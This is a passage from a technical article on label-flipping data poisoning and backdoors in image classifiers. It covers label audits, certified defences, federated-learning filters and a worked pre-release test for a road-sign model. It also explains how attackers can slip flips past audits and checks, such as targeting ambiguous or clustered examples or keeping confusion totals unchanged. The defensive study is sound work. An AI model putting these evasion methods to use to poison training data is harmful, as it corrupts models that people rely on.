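For example, a training set might have 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs. Before any attack, the audit counts 40 likely dogs among the images labelled "cat" and 40 likely cats among those labelled "dog". It leaves out a fifth of the images, so the scaled estimate is 50 in each direction. An attacker then relabels 50 dogs as cats, and the audit counts 40 of them. Ignoring other classes, the table becomes:

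| Given label | Likely cat | Likely dog | Images with this label | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3,960 | 80 | 5,050 | 100 |
| Dog | 40 | 3,920 | 4,950 | 50 |

If each doubtful label were equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two raw counts, a and b, would have a standard deviation of √(a + b). Here

z = (80 − 40)/√(80 + 40) ≈ 3.65

Ten classes form 45 pairs when direction is ignored, and the Bonferroni correction for 45 checks requires a z of about 3.26. The audit therefore detects an attack that changed only 1% of the dog labels. With half as many doubtful labels in each cell, z would be about 2.6, and the audit would miss the attack.

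The attacker could restore the balance by also relabelling cats as dogs. Against an ideal learner, those extra flips would partly cancel the attack. A memorising network would make errors in both directions, which some attackers might accept.

Northcutt and colleagues' counts for ImageNet's training set show both the appeal of this comparison and its main weakness. They found 437 likely chameleons labelled "green lizard" and 435 likely green lizards labelled "chameleon". But they also found 645 likely missiles labelled "projectile" and only 433 likely projectiles labelled "missile". That difference has a z of about 6.5, which is still significant after correcting for all of ImageNet's class pairs, though it can be explained without poisoning. A missile is a kind of projectile, so "projectile" is a reasonable label for a missile, while the reverse is often wrong.

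A better baseline is therefore the count for the same pair in an earlier version of the dataset or in another supplier's data. The defender should also repeat the audit with several models, because a model that slightly favours one class can shift many of these counts at once.

### Flips that the audit misses

Flips are hardest to find among ambiguous examples. If 30 of 50 people call a photo a cat and 20 call it a dog, a well-trained model might give cat 0.6 and dog 0.4. Neither probability is likely to reach its threshold, so if an attacker changes the label from "cat" to "dog", confident learning leaves the photo out, and a reviewer can't be sure that "dog" is wrong.

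Clear examples can also escape the audit if the attacker chooses them well. Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, and its thresholds work well when that holds. If the attacker relabels 60% of 5,000 dogs as cats at random, and the model learns the exact label frequencies, every dog gets a predicted probability of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. The thresholds are 0.85 for cat and 0.4 for dog, so each dog meets only the dog threshold and the audit still identifies it correctly.

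By contrast, the audit reports no wrong labels in the earlier example, where the attacker relabels only black dogs. If 250 of 400 black dogs carry the label "cat", the model learns to give them a probability of 0.625 for cat and 0.375 for dog. If it gives every other cat and dog a probability of 1 for the correct class, both thresholds are about 0.98. Black dogs reach neither threshold, so the audit leaves them out.

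A simpler audit that takes the model's most probable class as the true one would treat all 400 black dogs as cats and flag the 150 that still have correct labels. Deleting those 150 would leave only the mislabelled black dogs in the data. Cross-validation can't prevent this because all four parts of the data contain the same pattern, so the audit models learn the same confusion.

Label audits also can't be expected to find clean-label poison, since its labels are right.

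### Auditing with features that never saw the labels

One remedy is to compare images with a network that was never trained on the suspect labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this on FLIP, the backdoor attack that changes only labels. They changed 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels, attacked four class pairs, and retrained the victim network after each defence to see whether the backdoor still worked.

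Their simplest audit finds the 20 training images most similar to each image and calculates the share with a different label. They applied the same check to three sets of image features. To compare them, they used a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a random flipped example gets a higher suspicion score than a random untouched one. Guessing gives 0.5. For dog→cat, the results were:

| Source of the image features | AUROC |
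|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public network trained without labels | 0.967 |
| Same design as the first, trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

The last row is a control, since a defender with clean labels wouldn't need an audit. It shows that the first network's features were almost useless for this check because of the poisoned labels, not because of the network's design.

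A second audit, also using DINOv2, compares each image with the average features of every class. It first drops the 20% of each class farthest from the class average, to reduce the influence of flipped examples. An image is suspicious if it is closer to another class's average than to the average for its own label. This audit gave the best protection against an attacker who didn't adapt to it. The table below also gives the number of source-class images that could be given the target label without standing out, because at least half of their 20 nearest neighbours already have that label.

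| Class pair | Images that wouldn't stand out | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck→deer | 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Automobile→truck | 72 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat→dog | 82 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog→cat | 265 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The audit removed the attack on the pair with no such images and left about a quarter of it on the other three. This suggests that similarity between classes helps an attacker hide, even where it isn't needed to make the attack work. But only one of the four pairs had none of these images, and among the other three, having more of them made no difference to the final success rate. A clean network also classifies 6.1% of dog images with the trigger as cats, so the attack doesn't account for all of the remaining 24.3%.

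Dey and Islam compared the DINOv2 audit with SPECTRE, a defence that FLIP's creators recommend. SPECTRE looks for unusual groups of examples in the features of a network trained on the poisoned labels. For truck→deer, it reduced the attack's success rate to 0.97% but deleted 10,000 images, compared with 2,981 for the DINOv2 audit. For dog→cat, the success rate was still 51.3% after SPECTRE deleted 10,000 images, while the DINOv2 audit deleted 2,728. Including the final training run, the DINOv2 audit took 1.08 times the computation of ordinary training, while SPECTRE took twice that of ordinary training because it needs an extra network.

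A high AUROC didn't guarantee a safe model. On dog→cat, confident learning with DINOv2 features scored 0.959, slightly above the class-average audit's 0.951. But when each method deleted 2,728 images, attack success was 67.3% after confident learning and 25.7% after the class-average audit. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but the defender deletes only the images at the top, where confident learning put many more untouched images.

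These success rates are for images with the trigger, but overall accuracy gives some indication of confusion on images without it. The dog→cat attack changed the labels of 1,416 dogs, or 28% of the class, and lowered overall accuracy by about 3.2 points. If dogs accounted for the whole loss, their recall fell by about 32 points, close to what a memorising network would lose. The audit recovered all but 0.7 points of the lost accuracy, so it probably removed most of the confusion on images without the trigger.

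An attacker who knows the audit can choose flips that receive low suspicion scores. In a dog→cat test of such flips, the class-average audit found only 1.4% of them, while the neighbour check found 58.5%. Restricting the attacks to these flips weakened them, and they succeeded less than 30% of the time even with no defence. That rate may understate the danger, since the simulated attacker couldn't fully redesign its attack around the audit.

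DINOv2 also suits this test unusually well. Its features can be used to classify 96.3% of CIFAR-10 images correctly by comparing each image with those whose features are most similar. Dey and Islam warn that the audit may work less well on medical scans or satellite photos, which look less like DINOv2's training images.

### Asking independent annotators

New annotators who can't see the existing labels can settle many doubtful cases. If an attacker relabelled a clear photo of a dog as a cat, three people would almost certainly agree on "dog". Unlike an audit model, they can't learn a confusion from the poisoned labels. They may also find different errors from the model. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning found in CIFAR-10 didn't match those that people recognised.

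Annotators should therefore check a random sample from each class as well as the flagged examples. In the black-dog case, confident learning flagged nothing, but 250 of the 5,250 images labelled "cat" were dogs. A random sample of 100 of those images would contain about five dogs, and an annotator would probably notice that they were all black.

New labels for ambiguous photos are more informative about a group than about any single photo. For example, annotators might call each of 200 photos a cat 60% of the time and a dog 40% of the time. If the original labels followed the same odds, about 80 photos would be labelled "dog", with a standard deviation of about 7. If 120 have that label, chance is a very unlikely explanation, even though no single label is clearly wrong.

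Extra labels help only if the attacker can't influence their source. For example, *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can exploit disagreement between antivirus software and machine-learning malware detectors to corrupt the detectors' training labels.

### Voting among separately trained models

Other defences limit how much each remaining wrong label can affect the classifier. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so changing one example can't move others. Training must also be repeatable, or votes could change by chance.

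In the version designed for label flips, the rule ignores labels. Each flip then affects only one model, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 100 models classify a photo, with 60 votes for dog, 30 for cat and 10 for horse. Each vote that switches from dog to cat narrows the gap by two, so 15 switches produce a 45–45 tie. Switching 25 votes from dog to horse produces a 35–35 tie, with cat still at 30.

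For a winning class s with n_s votes and another class t with n_t votes, the number of flips that can't make t win is

r = (n_s − n_t − b)/2, rounded down

where b is 1 if the tie-breaking rule favours t and 0 if it favours s. In the example, 14 or 15 flips can't turn the prediction into "cat", depending on the rule, and 24 or 25 can't turn it into "horse". The guarantee is therefore weaker for classes that the models already confuse. It also applies to data that are already poisoned. If a defender gets this vote and the data contain at most 14 flipped labels, clean data would have given the same prediction.

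These numbers also give an upper limit on the pair confusion rate. Suppose 1,000 models vote on 1,000 test dogs, and for 900 of the dogs, the winning class is more than 200 votes ahead of cat. An attacker with 100 flips can't get the ensemble to call any of those 900 dogs cats, so the dog→cat rate can't exceed 10%. A defender can calculate this limit for every class pair without simulating any attacks.

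### What the guarantee costs

More models allow a larger guarantee, but each one trains on less data. With k models, no prediction can be guaranteed against more than k/2 changed votes. The table gives accuracy on clean data and the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images keep a correct prediction. In the "any change" version, the attacker can also add, remove or alter images, and altering one counts as two changes.

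| Dataset | Protects against | Models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated for half of the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Any change | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Any change | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flips | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flips | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | Label flips | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
| Traffic signs (43 classes) | Label flips | 50 | 97.1% | 25 |
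| Traffic signs (43 classes) | Label flips | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

Ordinary networks in the experiments described earlier reached about 92% to 95% on CIFAR-10, so protecting against label flips lowers accuracy by a few percentage points, while protecting against any change lowers it by more than 20. The label-flip version is more accurate because all its models share features that a network learned from the whole set of images without labels, so with 1,000 models, each needs only about 50 labels. This version assumes the images are trustworthy and gives no guarantee against altered ones.

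A guarantee against 392 flipped labels covers 0.8% of CIFAR-10's labels, but nearly 8% of the labels in one class. Since targeted attacks often concentrate on one class, they can easily exceed this limit. When FLIP changes 1,500 labels, it far exceeds the 500 flips that a defense with 1,000 models could guarantee against even in theory. The guarantee also leaves out up to half of the test images. These could include most cats and dogs, so defenders should report the guarantee separately for each class.

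*Run-Off Election* (2023) tries to get larger guarantees from the same kind of vote by adding a second round between the two leading classes. If all ten models that voted for horse preferred dog to cat, dog would win that round 70–30, and cat would need 20 changed votes for a tie instead of 15. An attacker could also try to get horse into the second round, so the guarantee depends on which attack is easiest. *Run-Off Election* calculates it from separate guarantees for one class against another.

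*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves a different part of the calculation, the original method's assumption that a single flip is always enough to change a model's vote. Someone who can examine the models may be able to prove that a model needs more. If every model needed at least two flips, 15 changed votes would require at least 30.

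Splitting the data works badly when labels are scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this on Cora-ML, a dataset whose examples form a network and fall into seven classes. Accuracy was about 40% with 80 parts, compared with 79% for a single model. With 281 parts, each model had an average of four labels, too few to cover the seven classes. Gosch and colleagues reduce the problem by having each model generate extra labels from the few it has.

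### Certificates based on random or worst-case flips

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, use a different kind of vote. In principle, they retrain a classifier many times on all the data, flipping each label at random with probability q, and take the most common prediction. If one prediction is common enough, a few deliberate flips can't overturn it, because they hardly change the overall mix of random labels. For two classes, the prediction is safe from r flips if

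r ≤ log[4p(1 − p)] / (2(1 − 2q) log[q/(1 − q)])

where p is the share of the vote for the winning class. With p = 0.999, this guarantees 8 flips for q = 0.3 but only 1 for q = 0.1. Raising q doesn't automatically help, though, because noisier labels also make the vote closer.

Guarantees against many label flips require extremely one-sided votes. With q = 0.12, a guarantee against 175 flips would require the losing class's share of the vote to be below about 10⁻²³⁰, which is too small to confirm by retraining. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use linear classifiers on fixed features, for which they can bound that share mathematically. This also makes the method about as fast as ordinary classification on most of their datasets.

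On CIFAR-10, their method guaranteed correct predictions for half of the test images against 175 flips, a number that Levine and Feizi later more than doubled. The benefit was clearer on a set of 1,800 training photos of dogs and fish. An attacker could change an undefended model's prediction for more than 99% of test photos with at most 23 flips per photo. The smoothed classifier guaranteed correct predictions for 81.3% of the photos against 23 flips.

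Guarantees can be much larger when the classes are easy to tell apart. For the handwritten digits 1 and 7, a special version of Levine and Feizi's method classified 95.5% of test images correctly and guaranteed that all those predictions would stay correct even if up to 5,952 (46%) of the 13,007 training labels were flipped. This is close to the one-half threshold for clear inputs.

Both voting and smoothing can underestimate how secure a prediction is. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates the worst effect that a given number of label flips can have. A very wide neural network behaves like a support vector machine with a particular measure of similarity between examples, so finding the worst flips becomes an optimisation problem that standard software can solve exactly. For networks of finite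 width, the result holds only with high probability.

Sabanayagam and colleagues also calculate the effect of one set of label flips on the whole test set. This models an attack on an entire class more closely than do certificates that let the attacker choose different flips for every test input. But the calculation includes a variable for every pair of labelled examples, or 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10's training set, so it is practical only for datasets with few labelled examples.

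### Training against simulated flips

A defender can also train a model on labels deliberately changed to harm it, so that it depends less on any single label. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) does this with a support vector machine, whose boundary depends most on a subset of the training examples. In each round, the paper's method, FLORAL, finds the examples that most influence the current model, flips the labels of a random selection of them, and updates the model using the changed labels.

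They tested FLORAL on movie reviews labelled positive or negative, using features from the language model RoBERTa. The table gives accuracy at the end of training:

| Labels flipped | FLORAL | Plain support vector machine | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 77.2% |

FLORAL did much better than RoBERTa when many labels were wrong, but most of that advantage probably came from training a simple classifier on fixed features, since a plain support vector machine did almost as well. The simulated flips helped more on a small artificial dataset, where FLORAL reached 76.8% accuracy with 25% of labels flipped, compared with 71.7% for the plain support vector machine.

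Both tasks have only two classes. For more classes, Bal and colleagues train one classifier per class to distinguish it from all the others, each with its own simulated attacker. The cat classifier's attacker can relabel dogs as cats, but it favors dogs over other animals only if they are the most influential examples. A defender worried about dogs being mistaken for cats could restrict the simulated flips to that pair, but the model might then gain no protection against flips from other classes.

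## Checking every class and every pair before release

Label audits can miss well-chosen flips, and certificates cover only a limited number of flips, so a team also has to test the trained model. Testing matters even more in federated learning, because the server can't access the training data to audit it. Some defences test the combined model after each round of training, and others check each participant's update for signs of an attack.

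### A vote on every new model

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) lets the participants in federated learning test each new model on their own data and vote on whether to accept it. The server doesn't need to inspect individual updates, so the method works with secure aggregation.

Each round, the server combines the updates into a new model and sends it to ten randomly chosen participants, along with the most recently accepted models. A participant with N examples calculates two error rates for every class y:

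source-focused error = (class-y examples that the model gets wrong)/N

target-focused error = (examples of other classes that the model calls y)/N

In a confusion matrix of counts, the first error rate for a class is its row total without the diagonal cell, divided by N, and the second is the same calculation for its column. The participant then subtracts the new model's error rates from those of the last accepted model. With ten classes, this gives 20 differences that describe how the model's errors changed in that round.

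The participant calculates the same 20 differences for earlier pairs of successive models and checks whether the latest change is unusual. It uses the *local outlier factor*, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. A typical point scores about 1, and an isolated one scores higher. The participant votes to reject the model if the latest score is above the average for the last few accepted changes. If at least five of the ten participants vote to reject, the server discards the model and goes back to the previous one.

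Andreina and colleagues tested this with one malicious participant, who sent an update strong enough to replace the global model. On CIFAR-10, the attack made the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset spread over 3,550 participants, it made the model classify one whole class as another. The look-back window is the number of earlier changes the test uses. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between participants and server.

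| Dataset and voters | Look-back window | Clean models rejected | Poisoned models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, participants | 10 | 0.7–2.1% | 0–10% |
| CIFAR-10, participants | 20 | 2.1–2.9% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, participants | 30 | 0–2.1% | 20–60% |
| CIFAR-10, server alone | 20 | 11.4–19.3% | 0% |
| FEMNIST, participants | 10 | 0% | 100% |
| FEMNIST, participants | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| FEMNIST, server alone | 20 | 0–17.9% | 0% |

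The vote explains much of the low false-alarm rate. If each of ten voters had a 15% chance of rejecting a clean model, and they erred independently, five or more would reject it only about 1% of the time.

The perfect detection rates are less certain than they look. All the miss rates in this test are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each setting used only ten poisoned models, although the paper describes three in each of five runs. If all ten were caught, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. Andreina and colleagues also used these results to choose the window of 20. On FEMNIST, a window of 10 would have missed every attack.

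They also tested an attacker who adjusted the poisoned update until it passed the check on the attacker's own data. The server alone missed a third of these attacks in two of the three data splits, but the participants and server together caught all of them, evidently because other people's data are hard for an attacker to anticipate. Even so, up to half of the honest voters misjudged these models, which limits how many malicious voters the system can tolerate. If there are two malicious voters and four of the eight honest ones are wrong, only four vote to reject, and the default requires five.

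BaFFLe did worse in a later test. In *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) attacked image and text classifiers with backdoors triggered by a small square or an added word. With four of ten participants malicious, which is more than BaFFLe can be expected to handle, an average of more than 45% of inputs with the trigger were still misclassified. Zhang and colleagues also point out a more basic weakness, that BaFFLe can't detect an attack that leaves the errors on ordinary data unchanged. It is therefore better suited to detecting whole-class confusions, like the one on FEMNIST, than backdoors that rely on a trigger.

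### Totals that hide changes in single cells

BaFFLe checks row and column totals, which can stay the same while the confusion between particular classes changes. In this invented example, a reference model and a suspect model each classify 1,000 cats, 1,000 dogs and 1,000 deer. Each cell gives the reference count, then the suspect count.

| True class ↓ / Predicted class → | Cat | Dog | Deer | Errors in row |
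|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 920 → 920 | 40 → 10 | 40 → 70 | 80 → 80 |
| Dog | 40 → 70 | 920 → 920 | 40 → 10 | 80 → 80 |
| Deer | 40 → 10 | 40 → 70 | 920 → 920 | 80 → 80 |
| Errors in column | 80 → 80 | 80 → 80 | 80 → 80 | |

The suspect model mistakes 75% more dogs for cats, but every class has the same recall and precision as before, so a check of the totals finds no change. A test of the dog→cat cell does detect the increase, with a z of about 2.9, above the 2.64 required after correcting for six pairs.

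With K classes, a confusion matrix has K(K−1) error cells but only 2K error totals, one for each row and column. One total is redundant because the row totals and the column totals add up to the same number. That leaves K² − 3K + 1 independent ways to change the cells without changing any total, which is one for three classes and 71 for ten. With four or more classes, changing four cells is enough. For example, 30 more dogs might be classified as cats and 30 fewer as horses, while 30 more deer are classified as horses and 30 fewer as cats.

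An attacker can't hide a large confusion this way, because the method only redistributes errors the model already makes. In the example, the dog→cat count can't rise above 80 without lowering dog recall. An ordinary label flip also increases errors in both the source row and the target column. Cell-level checks matter most for small attacks, and for classes where one wrong answer is much worse than another. For example, mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit is more dangerous than mistaking it for a no-entry sign.

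Totals are still a sensible choice for BaFFLe's voters because each voter has few images. In the CIFAR-10 test, each participant had at most about 500, or 50 per class. If 1% of the images in one class were misclassified as a particular other class, a participant with 50 images of the first class would see at least one such error only about 40% of the time. A server could get larger counts by adding up the participants' confusion matrices under secure aggregation, but malicious participants could then report false numbers.

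### Signs of an attack in the last layer

If the server can see individual updates, it can also look for the attack there. The last layer of the network is the best place to look, because it has a separate set of weights for each class. During training, the error signal for class c is p_c − y_c, where p_c is the predicted probability and y_c is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for every other class. Suppose a model gives a photo of a dog 60% for dog, 37% for cat and 3% for truck:

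| Label on the photo | Dog signal | Cat signal | Truck signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | −0.40 | +0.37 | +0.03 |
| Cat | +0.60 | −0.63 | +0.03 |

A negative signal raises a class's score and a positive one lowers it. Honest and malicious participants therefore push the dog and cat weights in opposite directions, but push the truck weights in the same direction.

In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) trained the same CIFAR-10 participant twice, once with the original labels and once with all its cat images relabelled as dogs. The two full updates, with about 11 million parameters each, differed in direction by only 0.41 degrees. The angle was 115 degrees for the cat and dog weights in the last layer, and 18 degrees for the other classes' weights in that layer.

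Tolpegin and colleagues had already used the last layer to find malicious participants, checking one possible source class at a time. From each update, the server keeps only the changes to the weights for that class. It collects these over many rounds and rescales them to have the same mean and spread. It then plots each update as a point in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. If someone is flipping labels from that class, the malicious updates should form a separate cluster.

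One plot covers all target classes, so a ten-class model needs ten plots instead of 90. In tests with 2% to 20% malicious participants, the two groups were visibly separate, even though the plots combined 190 rounds while the model kept changing. But Tolpegin and colleagues judged the clusters by eye and reported no detection or false-alarm rate. They also gave every participant a similar mix of classes.

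Jebreel and colleagues automated the search. Their defence finds the two classes whose last-layer weights change most and treats them as the likely source and target. It then splits the updates into two groups based on those weights and discards the smaller or more tightly clustered group. In a CIFAR-10 test with 40% of participants malicious and the classes unevenly distributed, the standard deviation of source-class accuracy during training was 15% of its mean with the defence, compared with 28% under plain averaging and 14% with no attack. Because the method always discards one group, it excludes some participants even when nobody is attacking.

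*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by first learning what normal updates look like. For the first 5 to 15 rounds, the server assumes nobody is attacking. It measures how similar the participants' last-layer updates are, keeps the larger of two clusters, and records the mean and standard deviation of the similarity scores. In later rounds, it excludes any participant whose score is too many standard deviations from that mean.

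The GShield tests used 50 participants who held different mixes of classes, and covered two network-traffic datasets and two image datasets. The table gives source-class recall for GShield with five safe rounds and for the best and worst of four other defences.

| Dataset | Malicious participants | GShield | Best other defence | Worst other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 (traffic) | 5% | 79.5% | 36.2% | 14.6% |
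| CIC-Darknet2020 (traffic) | 10% | 88.4% | 79.9% | 60.2% |
| CIC-Darknet2020 (traffic) | 25% | 76.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (traffic) | 25% | 83.7% | 59.9% | 53.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 25% | 92.3% | 88.8% | 80.5% |
| EMNIST digits | 25% | 97.9% | 87.3% | 85.0% |

GShield had the highest recall in every row, but the paper's headline gain of 43% to 65% comes from the first row alone, and the paper's text attributes it to the other traffic dataset. With twice as many malicious participants, recall for the best other defence rose from 36.2% to 79.9%, and GShield's lead shrank to 8.5 points. More attackers shouldn't improve a model, so the results for that dataset probably vary a lot between runs.

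GShield also depends on its safe rounds, because an attacker who takes part from the start could become part of the server's baseline for normal behavior. A longer safe period didn't always help. On the EMNIST digits with 25% malicious participants, recall fell from 97.9% with five safe rounds to 88.4% with fifteen.

### Honest participants who look like attackers

These defences look for unusual participants, but honest participants can also be unusual. A hospital that treats mostly one disease will send updates that differ from everyone else's. Jebreel and colleagues studied the extreme case, in which each of 100 participants held images of only one digit. Ten participants had only 7s, and four of them relabelled these as 1s. The malicious updates looked much like those of honest participants who held real 1s.

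Their solution for this case is to choose the number of clusters based on the data, find any two that mainly affect the same class, and discard the smaller one. This worked in their test, but it assumes that honest participants with data from the target class outnumber the attackers. The method also discards every update that doesn't belong to a cluster. If only one hospital has patients with a rare disease, the defence could exclude that hospital's updates and cause the loss of recall it was supposed to prevent.

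Honest participants can also be too similar. FoolsGold, an earlier defence, gives less weight to participants whose updates resemble one another, assuming that attackers send similar updates because they share a goal. Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) tested it in *AntiFLipper* on MNIST with 40% malicious participants, who swapped the digits in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on). When all participants had similar data, average accuracy was 52% with no defence and 0.4% with FoolsGold. Jebreel and colleagues saw a similar failure and explain that the honest updates were so alike that FoolsGold suppressed them and let the malicious ones through.

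Rahman and colleagues also describe Tolpegin and colleagues' method as weak when participants have different mixes of classes. But in their own test on unevenly distributed MNIST digits, the method reached an average accuracy of 96.8%, close to the best result of 97.0%. This is not a hard test for the method, because swapping all ten digits affects every class's weights, while flipping a single pair would leave fewer traces.

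Their own defence, AntiFLipper, measures the current model's accuracy on each participant's data and gradually reduces the influence of participants with below-average accuracy. It permanently removes a participant after six rounds below a trust threshold. They acknowledge that this can remove honest participants with persistently unusual data, and that attackers could flip only some of their labels to stay above the threshold. They don't report how many honest participants the method removed.

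Trusted data on the server can reduce these errors. Zhang and colleagues run each participant's model on 100 clean test inputs per class and compare how far apart it places each pair of inputs. In a test with MNIST 1s relabelled as 7s, the method found every malicious participant. Its false-alarm rate with uneven data was 2.5%, which corresponds to one honest participant. The FLTrust defence gives more weight to updates that agree with one the server computes from its own trusted examples. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's sketch experiment, with 64% of circles relabelled as donuts, the model mistook 4 of 500 test circles for donuts under FLTrust and 63 under plain averaging.

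A team using any filter should compare the recall of every class, as well as average accuracy, with and without the filter when the team has no reason to suspect an attack.

### A trusted test set for a ten-class model

A team that trains on its own servers can run a more sensitive check, since it can build a large test set and retrain the model as often as its resources allow. Suppose such a team is about to release a classifier for ten types of road sign. The numbers that follow are invented, but the limits come from standard statistics.

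The team first lists the five class pairs that would be most dangerous to confuse, including stop→speed limit and give way→priority road. The source class in each pair is a stop, give-way or no-entry sign. For each pair, the team wants 95% confidence that the true confusion rate is below 0.3%, whatever the rate was in earlier models.

This determines how many images each source class needs. If a model makes no errors of a given kind on n images, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n. With 1,000 stop signs, the model therefore passes only if it makes no stop→speed limit errors, and a good model with a true rate of 0.02% would fail 18% of the time. With 3,000 stop signs, the team can allow up to three errors, and the same model would fail only 0.3% of the time. The team collects 3,000 images for each of the three critical source classes and 1,000 for each of the other seven, for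 a total of 16,000.

For some classes this may be impossible. If a sign is rare and the team has only 50 photos of it, even a perfect result supports an upper limit of only about 6% on the error rate. The release report should then describe the class as untested instead of passed, and a person could confirm the model's answer wherever an error would be serious.

An attacker might also corrupt the test set. The team should use different suppliers and annotators for the test data than for the training data, and have other people relabel a random sample. If 1% of the labels in a class are false, a random sample of 300 from that class has a 95% chance of containing at least one false label. The team should also keep the test images secret, because an attacker who knows them could tune the poison so that the model behaves well on exactly those images, as in the adaptive attack on BaFFLe.

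### Limits for the other pairs

The other 85 pairs matter less individually, so the team only checks whether the model confuses them more than it should. It trains ten reference models on the last version of the training data it has reason to trust, changing only the random seed. It then calculates the mean and standard deviation of each pair's error count. It does the same for the total errors in each row and column, to catch attacks that spread their errors over many cells, which brings the number of checks to 105.

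Ten runs may agree by luck and give a standard deviation that is too small. For each check, the team therefore uses the largest of the measured standard deviation, the square root of the mean (the largest standard deviation that independent errors could produce), and 1. The limit has to be about five standard deviations above the mean to keep the chance of any false alarm near 5% over 105 checks. With 30 reference models, about 3.7 would be enough, because the estimates would be more reliable.

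An attacker can stay below such limits, so the check can't rule out an attack, but it restricts how much confusion an attacker can cause. Suppose the reference models mistake an average of 12 out of 1,000 road-works signs for pedestrian-crossing signs. The limit is then 12 + 5 × √12, or 29 errors, which leaves room for 17 more. If the model memorises its labels, relabelling 1% of the road-works signs adds about ten errors and would usually pass, while relabelling 5% adds about 49 and would almost certainly fail.

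That restriction weakens if the reference changes with every release. An attacker who adds 15 errors each time could reach 75 after five releases without any large jump. BaFFLe has the same problem in principle, since it compares each model with recently accepted ones. The team should compare every candidate with the original reference models as well as the latest ones. This comparison won't reveal poison that was already in the original data, but the fixed limits on the five dangerous pairs would still apply because they don't depend on any reference.

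### One release from test to decision

The team trains its candidate on the old data plus new photos from four suppliers. Overall accuracy is 0.2 points lower than the reference average, which is no cause for concern. These are six of the results:

| Errors counted | Test images | Reference mean | Measured standard deviation | Most errors allowed | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop → speed limit | 3,000 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3 | 1 |
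| Give way → priority road | 3,000 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3 | 3 |
| No parking → no entry | 1,000 | 20 | 5.5 | 47 | 33 |
| Road works → pedestrian crossing | 1,000 | 12 | 2.6 | 29 | **41** |
| All errors on road-works signs | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0 | 98 | 88 |
| All other signs called pedestrian crossing | 15,000 | 70 | 7.0 | 111 | 100 |

Only the road works→pedestrian crossing pair fails. Both totals that include it pass, so this model would have passed a check of totals alone.

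Next, the team uses votes from several annotators to separate clear photos from ambiguous ones. Of the 1,000 road-works photos, 850 are clear. The candidate made 27 errors on the clear photos, where the reference models averaged 3, and 14 on the ambiguous ones, where they averaged 9. Most of the extra errors are on clear photos, so ambiguity can't explain them.

If nearly all the new errors had been on ambiguous photos, the team would have had to check the labels on those photos first. But that result wouldn't have ruled out poisoning, because one-way flips that affect less than half of a class can produce the same pattern.

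The team then trains three more copies of the candidate with new random seeds. They make 38, 43 and 36 of these errors, so the cause is almost certainly in the data and not in one unlucky training run. To find it, the team trains four more models, each without one supplier's photos:

| Supplier left out | Road works → pedestrian crossing errors |
|---|---|
| A | 39 |
| B | 13 |
| C | 42 |
| D | 37 |

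The problem comes from supplier B. Independent annotators can label B's photos of the two signs without seeing the existing labels. If many road-works signs turn out to be labeled "pedestrian crossing", the team can correct the labels, retrain, and repeat all the checks, though it still won't know whether the supplier was dishonest or careless. If the existing labels look right, B's pedestrian-crossing photos may contain clean-label poison, and the safest choice is to leave them out.

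The team should write down its release rules before it sees any results, because a deadline makes it tempting to explain a failure away. A reasonable rule is to block the release if a dangerous pair exceeds its fixed limit, or if any other failure recurs in retrained copies. If a failure doesn't recur, the team should still discard the copy that failed, since its errors would affect users whatever their cause. The team can release another copy if most of the retrained ones pass, but training new copies until one passes would defeat the purpose of the test.

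The same checks can reveal a problem in a model already in use, for example after the team adds more test images. The team should then return to the latest earlier version that passes the current checks. The previous version may contain the same poison, so the team needs to keep several old models and a record of the data used to train each one. In federated learning, the team can resume training from the older model without the suspect participants. Tolpegin and colleagues saw quick recovery once attackers stopped taking part, which suggests that this need not take long.

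### Attacks that ordinary test data can't reveal

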